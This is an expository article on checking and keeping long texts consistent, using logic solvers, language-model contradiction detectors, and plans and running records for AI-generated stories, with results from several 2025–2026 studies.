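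Even a readable formal proof may not explain much. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) argues that a formal proof is more useful for study and teaching if its steps follow those of the human argument, which a proof checker does not require. For the Riemann hypothesis, Rubinstein used Claude and other AI tools to write a guide in the style of an ordinary mathematics paper. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Lean has checked the whole proof, so these gaps are only in the explanation. But Lean cannot check the guide's sentences, so a reader would have to find any mistakes in them, as with mistakes in a word problem.

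## How can a long text be kept consistent with itself?

A text is consistent if all of its statements could be true together, whether or not they are. A novel about a city that never existed can be consistent from beginning to end, and a company report can give the same wrong revenue on every page. But true statements cannot conflict, so a contradiction in a factual text proves that at least one statement is wrong, though not which one.

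### Conflicts that no pair reveals

The obvious check is to compare every statement with every other. A text with n statements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for 100 statements and about 50 million for a novel with 10,000.

Even that many comparisons can miss a contradiction. Suppose the advertisement for the bridge walk makes three statements:

1. The walk starts at 10 a.m.
2. The walk takes three hours.
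3. The walk ends at noon.

A walk cannot start at 10 a.m., take three hours and end at noon, although any two of these can be true together. If it starts at 10 and takes three hours, it ends at 1 p.m. If it starts at 10 and ends at noon, it takes two hours. If it takes three hours and ends at noon, it starts at 9.

A conflict can involve far more than three statements. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an extreme case, which a diary can illustrate. Each entry records whether someone flipped a light switch that day, and the last line says that the light ended the month as it began. This is possible only if the number of flips is even. If it is odd, the diary contradicts itself, but removing any single statement makes the rest consistent, so a checker that looks at only part of the diary will never find the contradiction.

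### When a solver can do the checking

Logicians call the question of whether a set of statements can all be true the satisfiability problem. It is NP-hard in general, like the knapsack problem, but solvers settle many practical cases quickly. Some solvers also handle numbers. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* describes such solvers (2026) as having two main parts, one for the logical structure and one for a subject such as arithmetic. For the guided walk, the input might be

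start = 10, length = 3, end = 12, end = start + length

and the solver would report that no values fit. The last formula does not appear in the advertisement. Readers know how starting times, lengths and finishing times are related, but someone has to tell the solver. Without that formula, it would find the advertisement consistent.

A solver is therefore practical for texts that make a limited number of statements about known quantities, such as timetables, budgets and puzzles. In *Logic.py* (2025), a language model turns each clue of a logic puzzle into code, and a solver looks for the answer. For example, one line of code requires the person who loves soup to live in the fourth house. As with Lean, the guarantee covers only the code, so if the model translated "ends at noon" as "ends at noon or later", the solver would not detect the contradiction in the advertisement.

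A long text is easier to keep consistent if the logic comes first and the prose is written from it. *SATBench* (2025) starts with a logical formula and has a model such as GPT-4o invent a setting for it, for example three musicians choosing between jazz and rock. The model then turns each part of the formula into a sentence, such as "Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz." The model can still get a sentence wrong, but each sentence only has to match one short formula. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) uses a similar method to write the clues of a detective story.

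The two programs can also take turns. In *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026), a solver decides which conditions should be true, and a language model tries to write text that fits. If the model fails, the solver rules out that combination and tries another.

### Asking a model to find the contradictions

Ordinary prose implies too much to translate fully into logic, so the checker is usually a language model. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tested how well models find plot holes. They had a model rewrite short stories by human writers, mostly fairy tales and legends, with an early fact reversed in each. They then joined each original first act to the rewritten later acts, so that the story contradicted itself. After human checks, they had 207 flawed stories and added 207 originals.

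A checker scored a point on a sound story if it reported no error, and on a flawed story if it identified a sentence on each side of the contradiction. The table gives the average score per story.

| Checker | Stories under 1,200 words | Stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports no error | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Compares sentences in pairs | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| o1 (medium reasoning effort) | 0.65 | 0.53 |
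| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second check of its findings | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| English students | 0.68 | – |

Comparing pairs of sentences did so badly because two that fit the story can seem to conflict out of context. The language models also raised false alarms, for example when a character was bluffing. The students' mistakes came mostly from overlooking details.

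These models are now old, and newer ones can search much longer texts. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, planted pairs of plainly contradictory statements in stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found all 120 contradictions, even when about 100,000 words separated the two statements. But it also reported a contradiction of the type being tested in 6 of 24 stories where the planted statements agreed. The test used only plain contradictions, so a model may still miss subtle ones.

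### How often generated stories contradict themselves

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a range of models write stories from 2,000 prompts, most of them asking for 8,000 to 10,000 words. A checker based on OpenAI's o4-mini looked for 19 types of error and had to quote the conflicting passages. It found 0.11 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most errors concerned factual details or the timeline, and the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length.

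The true rates are probably higher, because the checker found 55% of 1,000 planted errors in a separate test. Two professional novelists found only 14% or 17% (the paper gives both figures). But they each received a dollar per story and finished 200 stories in two days, so this is weak evidence of how many errors a careful editor would find.

The planted errors also tested detection rather than prevention. To prevent contradictions, the software has to give the model the relevant facts before it writes each passage.

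### Plans and running records

Planning fixes the main events before the model writes the story. In Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, a model first writes a premise of about 300 words, then an outline with a description and target length for each chapter. For longer stories it also writes a synopsis and divides the plot into acts. The outline then stays fixed, so in a murder mystery, for example, the murderer doesn't change halfway through. The model can still contradict itself about details it invents later, such as the colour of the murderer's car.

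A running record stores those details. NSTAgent's has three lists: the current state of each character, including location, knowledge and possessions; past events that are not in the outline; and promises that the story has yet to keep, such as an unexplained clue. For each chapter, the model does the following:

1. It reads the outline and the record, and can look up earlier chapters.
2. It writes the chapter and, if necessary, corrects errors in this chapter or an earlier one.
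3. It updates the record by replacing the characters' descriptions, adding events and promises, and removing promises that the chapter has kept.

Wan and Chen compared this with a system that used the same outlines but rewrote a summary of the story after every chapter. They used 100 prompts at each length, except at 100,000 words, where they used 50. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked roughly the last 10,000 words of each story against everything before them and counted the contradictions. The table gives the number of contradictions per 10,000 words.

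| Length of story | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: record | GPT-5.6 Luna: summary | GPT-5.6 Luna: record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 words | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 words | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

These counts are far higher than those in *Lost in Stories*, probably because a different model judged the stories under different instructions. The judge also tended to list one error under several types. The comparison between the two systems is more reliable than the totals, and it favours the record for long stories. At 100,000 words, a story cost about the same with either system, $1.32 with the record and $1.39 with the summary.

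Some of the improvement came from looking things up. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removing the record raised the count from 8.4 to 9.4, while removing the tools for reading, searching and correcting earlier chapters raised it to 9.8.

One story shows how a summary loses facts. In it, a videotape was dangerous only to people born after 1990, so birth dates mattered. Dr Vale said in one chapter that she was born in 1961. A later summary changed this to "approximately 1963", and near the end she gave her date of birth as 6 February 1963. In the version with a record, she said she was born in 1969, and later entries about her kept that year.

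A record also preserves mistakes. In a horror story by GPT-5.6 Luna, the opening chapter named a bishop Armitage, but a later chapter called him Haldane. The model entered Haldane in the record, and the following chapters used that name. NSTAgent does not automatically compare new entries with the earlier text, and the model rarely searched for anything.

A stricter design would give the bishop's name its own field and have an ordinary program reject any change the plot did not require. The software could also insert the name from that field wherever it occurs, as a template does, so the spelling would always be the same. Fields for the start, length and end of a walk would let a program check that the start and length add up to the end. These rules work only for facts that someone thought to give a field.

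The record also has to allow for change. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) counts two claims as contradictory only if they concern the same thing at the same time. A character who owned a yellow coat in chapter 1 can have a blue one in chapter 5. But if the software keeps only the latest description, it cannot check a flashback.

### Checking each scene before it enters the record

*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a check before each update to the record. For every scene, the system lists what must be true beforehand, what the scene must change and what it must not change. If Anna is to give Ben a key, for example, she must have it at the start, Ben must have it at the end, and nobody else may take it. The model writes the scene, the system checks it against the lists, and the model rewrites only the sentences at fault. A scene that still fails after a set number of repairs does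 not enter the record.

The results are promising but rest on only 20 prompts per length. For stories with a target of 3,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's errors fell from 1.07 to 0.13 per 10,000 words. Qwen3.5-Plus's fell from 0.17 to 0.04, but the underlying figures suggest that each set of 20 stories contained just one error. The rate fell because the story with the error was much longer in the second set.

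The check also depends on the model reading the scene correctly. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) applies a similar check to interactive stories and ends the story at the first violation. That would be a hard constraint if the checking were perfect, but there too the checking is done by language models, which can make mistakes.

### What repairs do to the prose

When a checker finds a contradiction, someone has to decide which statement to change. Changing any one of the three times in the advertisement for the walk would remove the contradiction, but only the organiser knows which time is wrong.

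For a collection of separate claims, He and colleagues try to delete as few as possible. A language model judges whether groups of claims are consistent, and the software narrows down the conflict:

1. If the whole collection is inconsistent, it tests each half.
2. If one half is inconsistent by itself, it continues with that half.
3. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must involve claims from each. It keeps one half fixed while it narrows down the other, then does the reverse.
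4. Once every remaining claim is essential to the conflict, it deletes one and tests the collection again.

With a reliable judge, finding a conflict among three of 100 claims takes a few dozen tests. He and colleagues tried this step-by-step method on groups of about 30 claims with two to six planted contradictions. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the valid claims when it had to pick out the largest consistent set in one step, and 97% with the step-by-step method. On a second collection, the single step did slightly better, at 98% compared with 96%. The contradictions in the first collection were all between two claims, so the results there are weak evidence about larger conflicts.

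Deletion is riskier in a story. In pure logic, removing a statement cannot create a contradiction, but a story's readers fill the gap with assumptions that may conflict with what remains. Ahuja and colleagues describe a fairy tale in which a dragon falls asleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. A model's summary left out the waking, so the dragon seemed to chase the prince while still asleep.

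Changing a fact late in a story can also mean rewriting earlier passages. If chapter 30 shows that an alibi was impossible, the author may have to change the scene that established it and every conversation that relied on it. *StoryState* (2026) limits this work in illustrated storybooks by keeping a separate description of each page. If the user gives a character green eyes, the software regenerates only the affected pages and then checks them.

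Small repairs may leave a story feeling patched together. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) suggests, only as a possible explanation, that models given requirements in stages may squeeze each one into the existing draft when a new plan would be better. Extensive rewriting can cause other problems. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that personal stories became more alike in style after language models rewrote them. The stories also lost words that link causes to effects, even when the prompt asked the model to preserve the writer's voice. These findings are a reason to change as few sentences as possible when fixing a contradiction, although the rewrites in the study were not made for that purpose.

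A rigid plan might flatten a story by keeping the model from using a better idea that comes up in chapter 10, but there is little evidence either way. In Wan and Chen's tests at 10,000 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stories written from NSTAgent's fixed outlines scored 9.0 out of 10 for writing quality, compared with 8.7 for stories written in one go. With GPT-5.6 Luna, both methods scored between 9.2 and 9.3. However, a language model gave these scores, and the researchers acknowledge that their consistency measure does not capture flattened style. A story can also avoid contradictions by adding very little, so it makes sense to score richness separately from consistency, as *When Stories Evolve* does.
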